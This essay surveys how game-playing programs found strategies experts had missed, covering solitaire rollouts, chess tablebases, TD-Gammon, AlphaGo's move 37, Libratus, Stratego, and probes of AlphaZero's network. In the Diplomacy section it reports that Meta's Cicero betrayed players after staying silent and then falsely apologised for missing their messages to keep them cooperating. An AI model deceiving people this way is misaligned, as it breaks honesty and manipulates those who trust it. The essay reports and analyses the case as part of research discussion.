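The programmers didn't need to know how to win 70 per cent of games to write this program. The simple strategy almost never brings a card back from a foundation, for example, but rollouts test that move along with all the others. The program carries nothing over from one game to the next, so all the improvement comes from search. However, Yan and colleagues admit that the program gives human players no simple strategy to follow.

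### From Ulam's solitaire to programs that play Go

Playing games out to see what happens is an older idea that also came from solitaire. In 1946, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was recovering from an illness and wondered how often a game he called Canfield would end in a win. He recalled trying to calculate the answer, then wondering whether it might be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins (quoted in Eckhardt, 1987). He soon saw that the new electronic computers could treat physics problems the same way.

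In a letter dated 11 March 1947, John von Neumann proposed following individual neutrons through a nuclear device, using random numbers to decide how far each one travelled and whether it scattered, was absorbed or split a nucleus. Eckhardt compares each neutron's history to a game of solitaire, and each random number to the turn of a card. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. This approach became known as the Monte Carlo method.

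The method's precision depends on the number of trials. If a game is winnable a fraction *p* of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error after *N* deals is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

About 82 per cent of Klondike deals are winnable. At that rate, Ulam's hundred deals would have given a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, even if he had played every one perfectly. A million deals reduce the margin to 0.075 points. Solvitaire's margin is 0.084, and most of the difference comes from the few deals it left unsettled. Blake and Gent don't know whether Ulam's "Canfield" was Klondike or the different game now called Canfield, so they measured both. The game now called Canfield is winnable 71.245 per cent of the time.

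Ulam was also interested in the patterns that develop in two-dimensional games with very simple rules, according to Metropolis (1987). Conway's Game of Life later became the best-known example.

In a game with an opponent, the average result of random games can be misleading. A move that wins against nine of ten possible replies looks excellent, but a good opponent will choose the tenth. Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Monte Carlo program for Go in 1993. In *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom recalls that people did not take it seriously.

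Coulom (2006) combined random games with minimax in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The program plays more of its random games through the moves that have done best so far, and does the same for the replies to those moves. When it has tried a position only a few times, it uses the average result as the position's value. As the number of games grows, that value shifts toward the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is, as in minimax.

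Coulom's program Crazy Stone used this method to win the 2006 Computer Olympiad tournament for Go on a small, 9-by-9 board. Later programs added a neural network to guide the search.

### Working backwards from checkmate

For chess endings with only a few pieces, a computer can work backwards through every position, as people do with 21 counters. The result is called an endgame tablebase. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits the method to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who described it in 1965.

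The program first labels every position in which White can give checkmate on the next move. It then looks for positions in which White has a move that leaves Black only replies leading to those already labelled, and labels these as wins in two. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new. Any position still without a label is one that White cannot force a win from. If $v_i$ is the set of positions that White can win within *i* moves, each round computes

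$$v_{i+1} = X_W\left(\overline{X_B(\overline{v_i})}\right)$$

A bar over a set means all the positions outside it, and $X_B$ and $X_W$ take back one move by Black and White respectively. The formula starts from the positions that White is not yet known to win. Taking back a Black move from these gives every position in which Black can escape by moving to one of them. Black has no escape in the remaining positions, and taking back a White move from those gives every position from which White can reach one of them. The full program must also handle captures, which lead to endings with fewer pieces.

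The program needs no evaluation function or advice about how to play, but it does need a great deal of memory. For a typical ending with six pieces and no pawns, Stiller had to consider 6,185,385,360 positions, even after treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Each round took two or three minutes on a machine with about 65,000 processors.

### Endings that experts had judged wrongly

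Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used this method in the 1980s to analyse endings with five pieces. Since at least 1634, chess writers had considered a queen against two bishops generally a draw. Thompson's program showed that the queen could win, though it might need 71 moves.

Two bishops against a knight was an even better-known case. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position that they thought would let the side with the knight draw, and most players came to regard the ending as a draw. The program showed that the bishops usually win, in at most 66 moves. A second, independent computer analysis also found that Kling and Horwitz were wrong.

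With six pieces, the wins became longer. John Roycroft, a leading endgame expert, wrote in 1972 that a rook and bishop against two knights was "known to be a draw". Stiller's program found that it is generally a win, though winning can take 223 moves. When White moves first, White wins from 96 per cent of positions, but that figure includes many in which White can take a piece immediately.

The result surprised most experts of the computer age, but Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian chess writer, had judged this ending correctly long before. He studied it in the early 1900s and called the defence hopeless. In 1940 the former world champion Max Euwe rejected this assessment, and later writers mostly agreed with Euwe.

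Stiller's longest win was 243 moves, with a rook and knight against two knights. This counts only the moves needed to capture a piece safely, after which winning is easy. Searches with more pieces have since found longer wins. In 2006, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval reported a 517-move win with seven pieces, and Bourzutschky later found a 584-move win with eight.

These discoveries conflicted with chess's fifty-move rule, which Ruy López had discussed in 1561. Under the rule, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A 66-move win with two bishops could therefore end as a draw in a tournament.

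In the 1980s the international chess federation, FIDE, allowed more than the usual fifty moves in a short list of endings, including two bishops against a knight. But computers kept finding more endings that needed extra moves, and in 1992 FIDE went back to fifty moves for all of them.

People could use some of the results. Stiller's program found a position with two queens on each side in which Black loses if it is Black's turn but can draw if it is White's. The mathematician Noam Elkies built a chess problem around it. With all four queens on the board, White's only winning move is a quiet one that gives no check and leaves Black with no safe move.

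### Checkers

Bellman wrote in 1961 that people could "confidently expect" a complete computer solution of checkers. Forty-six years later, in 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

The team worked backwards to build a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached it. They did not need the value of every position in between, because proving that a side can draw requires examining all of the opponent's moves but only one good answer to each. The proof therefore gives a way to draw from the start, but not the result of every position that a poor player might reach.

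The result surprised hardly anyone, since top players had long thought that checkers was a draw. Exhaustive search can confirm what people believe as well as overturn it, so listing only its surprises would make experts look worse than they were.

### The moves that Kasparov misread

Chess from the opening position is too large for either kind of proof. When IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, it searched as far as it could and estimated the rest. Software on 30 processors handled the first part of the search, and 480 custom chips handled the last few plies. The program looked further ahead where one side had only one good reply.

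Like Solvitaire, Deep Blue could safely skip much of the search. In Shannon's example, three moves lead at worst to +1, −7 and −6. Once the program has found that the first move guarantees at least +1, it can reject the second as soon as it finds one reply that leads to −7, without examining the other replies.

Kasparov won the first game of the match but lost the second. In that game, he expected Deep Blue to bring its queen forward and win pawns, as he thought a computer would. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns and moved its bishop to a central square, which took away his chances of active play. Kasparov thought this looked like human judgement, and hinted afterwards that a person might have intervened. IBM denied this and later published the machine's logs.

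Deep Blue's moves can be explained without human intervention. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, many of them unrelated to material, and a long search can show that winning pawns gives the opponent too much in return. Kasparov had a good idea of how earlier chess programs played, but Deep Blue played differently.

Deep Blue had made a stranger move near the end of the first game, when it was losing and moved a rook for no obvious reason. Looking for an explanation, Kasparov and his assistants found that a more natural move would have led to checkmate some 20 moves later, and concluded that the machine had probably calculated this.

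Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that, because of a bug, the program had failed to select a move and had picked a legal one at random. If so, Kasparov's team was wrong to think there was a deep reason for the move.

Some people speculate that this mistake made Kasparov too respectful of the machine in the second game, where he resigned in a position that analysts soon thought he could have drawn. The rook move is also a reason to be careful about treating surprise as evidence. A move may look strange because of a new strategy, an error in the program or an observer's wrong idea of how the program works, and someone who sees only the move can't tell which.

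The solitaire and endgame results are stronger evidence than a single move in a match because others can check them. Anyone can play through a winning sequence in solitaire, and a second program can calculate the same tablebase independently. To check a move from a match, researchers need the program's log or a way to repeat the search.

### What this means for Samuel's view

Samuel could accept all these results. Every label in a tablebase follows from the rules, and by Zermelo's theorem the 223-move win existed before anyone built a computer. The random rook move also fits his view, since it came from a bug that a programmer put in.

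Thompson gave his program only the rules and a method for working backwards, yet it overturned a judgement that had stood for more than three centuries. So rules and search, without any learning, are enough to produce strategies the programmer did not foresee.

Samuel also thought that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are. If being smarter means understanding the game better, tablebases are evidence against this, because Thompson did not need to know more about bishops and knights than the endgame experts did. Tablebases are consistent with a weaker version, in which people only have to understand how the program works, because Thompson understood that well. Testing the weaker version requires programs that follow rules their makers don't know.

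To test whether the strategies were unforeseen, researchers could ask endgame experts and programmers to record their verdicts on a set of endings before a computer works through them. Roycroft's 1972 judgements came close to such a test. He was wrong about the rook and bishop against two knights, but more cautious about the two bishops against a knight, which he called "controversial or unknown". A larger set of predictions that included the easy endings would show how often people learn something new from search rather than confirm what they already thought.

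## What learning programs found in backgammon, Go, chess and poker

Ken Thompson knew every rule his endgame program followed, but people who build a learning program write the procedure that adjusts it and may never find out why it rates one move above another. Since the early 1990s, learning programs have matched or beaten the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and several other games. Those results alone don't prove that the programs found anything new, because a program can win by playing familiar strategies with fewer mistakes. A play that experts had missed or rejected and that later proved good is better evidence.

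It also matters whether a program found its move by searching ahead. Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could judge positions better than its designer while looking no further ahead. A move that a trained network picks without searching helps answer that question much more than one found by a long search.

### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers round a track in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it all the way back, and players can also form blockades. Deep search is of little use because there are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. A good player therefore has to rely on judgement.

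Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a program that learned this judgement from self-play. TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in a position and estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, it scores the position that each legal move would produce and takes the best. During training, the weights changed after every move by this formula:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

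Here *w* stands for the weights, $Y_t$ for the estimate at move *t*, and α for a small number that sets how fast the program learns. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position *k*. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the earlier one was probably too low, so the formula raises it. It also raises the estimates for the positions before that, multiplying the correction by λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each move further back. If λ is 0.7 and the estimated chance of winning jumps from 0.50 to 0.60, the position just before the jump gets a correction proportional to 0.10, the one before it 0.07, and the one before that 0.049.

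At the end of the game, TD-Gammon uses the actual result in place of the next estimate, so its estimates have to agree with who won. Samuel's checkers program also compared earlier scores with later ones, but it needed a fixed piece term to keep it from settling on consistent but meaningless scores.

In early experiments Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit enemy checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded games by experts.

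Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, and the program became much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, trained on 1.5 million games according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon's best-known discovery concerns the opening. With a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly every expert of the previous 30 years had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent misses it, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting the two checkers furthest from home by moving one from the 24 point to the 23.

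Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from serious play.

A harder case came from the final of a major tournament in 1988, when Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. Three expert commentators approved of his play. TD-Gammon played two of the fours the same way but used the other two to advance its back checkers. In its rollouts, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point per game better than Sylvester's.

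These rollouts have a weakness, because they tested TD-Gammon's judgment using its own play. If it misplayed the positions that follow a slot, slotting would look worse than it is. Tesauro replies that experts had found rollouts reliable for most ordinary positions, even when a weaker program played them. The tournament results are more independent, and the experts who gave up slotting had money and reputations at stake.

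TD-Gammon relied little on search, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 looked only two plies ahead. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top-ranked players, analysed dozens of the program's games and thought it judged positions far better than he did. He found it weaker in positions where a person could calculate the answer, such as some endings. Chess programs of the time were better at calculating than at judging positions.

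The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good play and a mediocre one. Tesauro argues that it still chose good plays because the positions it compared were so alike that the errors mostly cancelled. If two plays are really worth 0.20 and 0.17 points and the program estimates them at 0.31 and 0.28, it still picks the right one.

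### The two networks in AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Before DeepMind built AlphaGo, the best programs had reached only strong amateur level. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combines rollouts and tree search with two neural networks.

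The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's move 57 per cent of the time. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and eventually beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without any search, this copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

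The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete games between people, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many lines of play. At each position in a line, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

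$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of the *N* simulations that have already tried the move. *P* is the prior probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. A move that people would often play gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move. At the end of a line of moves, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick rollout. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often.

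The search took its prior probabilities from the network that imitated people, although the copy improved by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the imitating network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

### How a 1-in-10,000 move can win the search

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play AlphaGo's move.

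If that figure was the move's prior probability, the formula shows how AlphaGo could still choose it. In a simple example, *c* is 1, values are chances of winning, and a position has only two moves, a familiar one with a prior of 0.9999 and an unusual one with a prior of 0.0001. The familiar move turns out to be worth 0.50, and the program provisionally gives an untried move the same value. The unusual move is worth 0.60, but the program can't learn this until it tries the move.

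| Times tried: familiar | Times tried: unusual | Score: familiar | Score: unusual | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4999 | 0.5001 | tries the familiar move |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5099 | 0.5001 | tries the familiar move |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0.50009999 | 0.50010000 | tries the unusual move |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0.5001 | 0.60005 | tries the unusual move again |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 0.5001 | 0.6000 | search ends; plays the unusual move |

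The first 9,999 simulations all go to the familiar move. By then its bonus has shrunk below 0.0001, and the program tries the unusual move. After that the prior hardly matters, since the unusual move has a higher average and the program keeps choosing it. But if the program had to stop after 15,000 simulations, it would play the familiar move because it had tried it about twice as often, even though it rated the unusual move higher.

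The example also depends on the two starting values being equal. If the familiar move were worth 0.52, a bonus of 0.0001 could never close the gap. Programs of this kind usually multiply every bonus by the square root of the number of simulations so far, so the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing. The unusual move then gets its first trial after about 58,000 simulations.

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey asks whether AlphaGo might never have examined the move, and finds nothing in DeepMind's paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move. With a growing bonus, the search will eventually try them all, but it may run out of time first. One version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's paper ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, which makes running out of time less likely.

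So move 37 probably came from learning and search together. The policy network, trained on human games, gave the move a very low probability, but the search selected it anyway, using simulations and a value network trained on self-play. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo 5–0, is therefore only partly right in calling its decisions "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", as quoted by Google Arts & Culture.

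Many people thought the move was new. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver's recollection that Go players suspected the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. They also quote Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program well was explaining the game. The colleague stopped in surprise, and people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out the move's purpose.

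AlphaGo might have won without the move, so it is harder to say how much the move contributed. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game AlphaGo lost, so a move's rarity isn't a sign of machine insight.

### AlphaGo Zero's corners and AlphaZero's chess

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet it rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, before replacing some with its own. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that over 40 days of training it found every joseki people play and later dropped some, including the knight's move pincer. Top players have since studied and adopted several of its replacements.

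The program played human openings before moving on to strange ones, so it hadn't simply missed the human ones. Still, dropping a sequence doesn't prove it is bad. If two sequences are equally good, self-play may settle on either more or less by accident.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. Its developers reported in *Science* in 2018 that it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing six and drawing 839. By the usual formula, that is a lead of about 52 rating points. AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn 72 in an earlier 100-game match, but critics objected that Stockfish had to play under an unusual time limit. The longer match used tournament-style clocks.

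AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It searched more selectively and evaluated positions with a trained network.

AlphaZero also played differently from earlier chess programs, often giving up pawns or pieces to make its remaining pieces more active. Kasparov said the positions it aimed for looked risky and aggressive to him, and he was pleased that its open, dynamic style resembled his own. The style was new for a computer, but people had long valued active pieces, and AlphaZero gave them reason to value activity more.

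### Libratus and the very large bet

In poker, players can't see one another's cards, so a good strategy has to be hard to read as well as strong. Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, beat four leading professionals in 2017. Noam Brown, one of its developers, described how it won in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. He said that with $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet $25 to $100, or perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

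A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that on the last round a player bets *b* into a pot of *p*, and either holds a winning hand or is bluffing. An opponent who calls wins *p* + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* otherwise. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when the share of bluffs among the bets is

$$q = \frac{b}{p+2b}$$

For a bet of $100 into a pot of $100, *q* is one third, so a player can mix five bluffs with every ten winning hands. For a bet of $10,000 it is 49.8 per cent, or nearly ten bluffs for every ten winning hands. Larger bets let the player bluff more often without giving the opponent a profitable reply. They also make the opponent's decision difficult. Brown recalls experts thinking for five minutes while holding the second-best possible hand.

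Bad poker players were already betting everything all the time before Libratus, and Brown says experts avoided large overbets partly for that reason. Libratus used them with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, and the professionals said after the match that they would use them more. The professionals lost even though Libratus's developers gave them a record every evening of all the hands it had held that day.

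Libratus worked out a rough strategy for the whole game through self-play and stored it in tables, then recalculated the later parts of each hand in more detail during play. Its bets therefore depended on both self-play and search, and Brown does not separate their effects in his account. Libratus did not use a neural network, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as based on one.

### Strange alliances in Diplomacy

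Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and they need allies to do well. Meta's program Diplodocus plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version in which players may not talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues about several of Diplodocus's strategies. Germany is traditionally a land power, but as Germany it built mainly fleets in the early game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets can't do much to defend Germany, so this left the country's western border open to France. Most French players did not attack, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat.

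In another game, the program played England and abandoned its whole homeland, the only place where a player can build new units. It took territory elsewhere that was easier to defend, later recaptured its homeland, and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra himself once played Austria in a game with Diplodocus as Italy. The program moved into one of his home provinces, which players usually treat as an act of war, but then repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, the program attacked him.

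Experienced players tend to avoid such gambles. Zijlstra thinks he would score better on average with the full German opening but still doesn't play it, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to the worst case, so they avoid risks that programs trained for the highest average result take. If so, a strategy may look original mainly because the program's goal differs slightly from the person's.

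Meta's other program, Cicero, played the full game and negotiated in English. Its designers kept its messages consistent with its plans, so it rarely lied about what it would do next. But a filter also removed messages that would hurt its position, so it often sent nothing to a player it was about to betray. On the next turn it might apologise for not having seen that player's message in time. Players often accepted the apology and kept cooperating.

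Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human games, where people say such things after a silence. The honesty rule covered plans, so it did not stop a false statement about the past. Cicero's designers had not programmed it to combine the excuse with a strategic silence.

Zijlstra is well placed to judge both programs, though he helped develop Cicero. Both learned from a great deal of human play before improving on it, and Diplodocus also planned during the game. Zijlstra's stories don't show how much the learning and the planning each contributed.

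### Stratego with and without search

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, including a flag to protect, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

DeepMind's program DeepNash was the first to come close to expert level at Stratego. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said that its level of play surprised him and that he expected it to do very well at a world championship. At a demonstration during the 2023 championship, it won 19 games and lost nine, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played against it.

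*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a much stronger program, Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost less than $8,000, while DeepNash's would have cost at least $3 million at similar prices.

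Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised the program for straying too far from random play and scaled each change in its strategy to the size of the penalty. They reduced both as training went on.

During a game, a separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program simulates up to 40 plies of play from many such guesses and uses the results to adjust its main network's move probabilities.

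This search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218, equivalent to scoring about 67 per cent against the version without it. When the researchers removed the term that kept the search close to the trained network, the rating fell to 1733, far below the network's rating without search, because the search was exploiting quirks of the network that real opponents don't share.

Players noticed that Ataraxos differs from humans in many ways. It puts valuable pieces near the front more often and hides its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It keeps its scouts, which are fast but weak, until late in the game, and tries bluffs that people consider much too risky. When losing, it stalls and harasses its opponent in ways that some players find rude. It also seemed uncannily lucky to players, because it always had the right piece in the right place.

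Ataraxos takes its starting arrangements straight from a trained network, which makes them the clearest case of learning without search. But Sokota and colleagues attribute these observations only to "players" and did not test the features separately, so nobody knows whether the corner flag helps or hurts the program.

The same group's program for Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, gives better evidence about learning in general. The program first played without search because part of its training was unfinished when the matches began. It still beat three two-time world champions, winning 91 of 150 games, losing 50 and drawing nine.

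Other games may depend more on search. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) attribute the success of Obscuro to advances in search. Obscuro is the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

### Generals.io and winning without a known novelty

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player expands an army across a grid and tries to capture the enemy's general. Players see only the squares next to their own territory, and turns last half a second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for the game in seven days on four graphics processors. The program had no human games to copy, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

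At first the program hardly ever captured a general by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers placed the two generals a few squares apart and increased the distance as the program improved. The finished program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

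Straka and colleagues describe feints and surprise attacks through unseen territory as possibilities in the game, but do not report that their program used them in a new way. They found that one part of the network seems to track where the enemy general might be. After the armies first met, but before the program had seen the general, this part picked the correct one of 64 regions on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. Human players also try to work out where the general is, so this may be an old skill that the program learned to use very well.

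The program does not search, so all of its strength comes from training. Some of its advantage over people may come from speed and steadiness, since it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds and never gets tired. The researchers have released replays of all 1,147 rated games from the trial, and expert players could check them for tactics that people haven't used.

### How Ashby and Holland come out of this

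Ashby supposed that a designer who could only tell a win from a loss could still get a machine with better judgement than any designer could write down. The Barrage Stratego program showed such judgement against world champions without searching during play. TD-Gammon is a less complete case, because the version given only the rules reached an intermediate level and the stronger versions used features Tesauro designed. Bigelow could still object that a large network may carry out something like look-ahead within a single evaluation, which turning off the search does not rule out.

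A backgammon experiment also supports Ashby's other idea, that the candidates could come from a random source. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair started with a network whose weights were all zero and trained it by simple hill-climbing, making random changes and keeping those that won games. The network became a competitive backgammon player without temporal-difference learning.

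Backgammon may suit such methods unusually well. Tesauro points out that the dice force a program to visit many kinds of position, whereas self-play in checkers or Go can get stuck in a narrow range where a terrible strategy works well against itself. Randomness helped, but as Bigelow said, the information about good play came from elsewhere, in this case the results of the games.

Holland's view would have been in doubt if these programs had only rediscovered what experts knew or calculated further ahead. Some did rediscover human ideas. In small experiments that Dharna and colleagues describe, programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game about trust, found tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other player cheats. A later program found a form of extortion that theorists had published only about ten years earlier. But the backgammon opening and the joseki that nobody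 had played before were not rediscoveries.

Many of the discoveries were strategies that people already knew and had mostly rejected, such as splitting the back checkers, betting far more than the pot and putting the flag in a corner. This fits Holland's belief that inventions are usually new combinations of familiar parts. Reviving known strategies is less impressive than talk of superhuman creativity suggests, but it did overturn some opinions that experts had held for decades.

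It is harder to settle the dispute over how good the new strategies are. An overbet with the right share of bluffs gives a perfect opponent no profitable reply, but a naval Germany works only while France fails to attack, and might stop working once enough people have seen it. In small games, researchers can tell the two kinds of strategy apart by calculating how much the best possible opponent would win against each one. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) say that for games as large as StarCraft, even finding an approximately unbeatable strategy is still computationally infeasible. A program for such a game can beat every opponent it has met and still have an undiscovered weakness.

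## Whether people can understand what the programs found

Wiener worried that people might understand a machine's strategy only after the machine had finished acting on it. AlphaGo Zero found new corner openings in 40 days of training, and AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. Both have been public long enough to show how much of their strategies people come to understand, and how quickly.

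People can understand what a program found in different ways. A Go player may use a new opening well without knowing how a network arrived at it, and an engineer may locate a calculation inside a network without getting better at Go. Samuel had some of both kinds of understanding because his checkers program printed its leading terms by name. AlphaZero's network instead produces thousands of unnamed numbers at every layer.

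### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained a 20-layer network for a million steps and saved copies along the way. For any chess position, each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The researchers asked whether these numbers correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

To look for a concept, they needed a program that could calculate it. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They calculated the concept's value, *c*, for up to 100,000 positions from human games. Then they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict *c* from a layer's activations, *z*:

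$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most of the weights in *w* end up at zero. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the concept for itself, which would reveal nothing about the network. McGrath and colleagues scored the probes for graded concepts on 30,000 new positions with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}$$

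A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than answering with the average value, $\bar{c}$, every time.

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. The predictions began to improve after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps a probe halfway through the network scored above 0.75. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. The network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material at first, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

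The probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with accuracy rising from layer to layer. The network therefore looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) notes that researchers have since found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. This supports Bigelow's doubt that anyone can fully separate judgement from analysis, even by switching off the search.

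McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish's formula. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen. The formula can ignore this capture because Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since the probe may have picked up something that tends to occur with it. Litman tested use more directly by disabling parts of Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. The tests showed where the network finds knight forks, though not how it finds them. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved that place almost one layer deeper in an eight-layer network.

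More important here, probes can find only concepts that somebody has already programmed, so they cannot find an idea that people lack.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such ideas. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involved something the program had learned late. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with weaker lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfied

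$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activations at the same step of a weaker line. Most weights in *v* are zero, so *v* picks out a small part of the network that is more active throughout the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an early version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose a version that rarely picked the same moves as the finished program in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

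To check for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 per cent. The filter is reasonable, but a concept can be rare in a sample of games and still be familiar to strong players.

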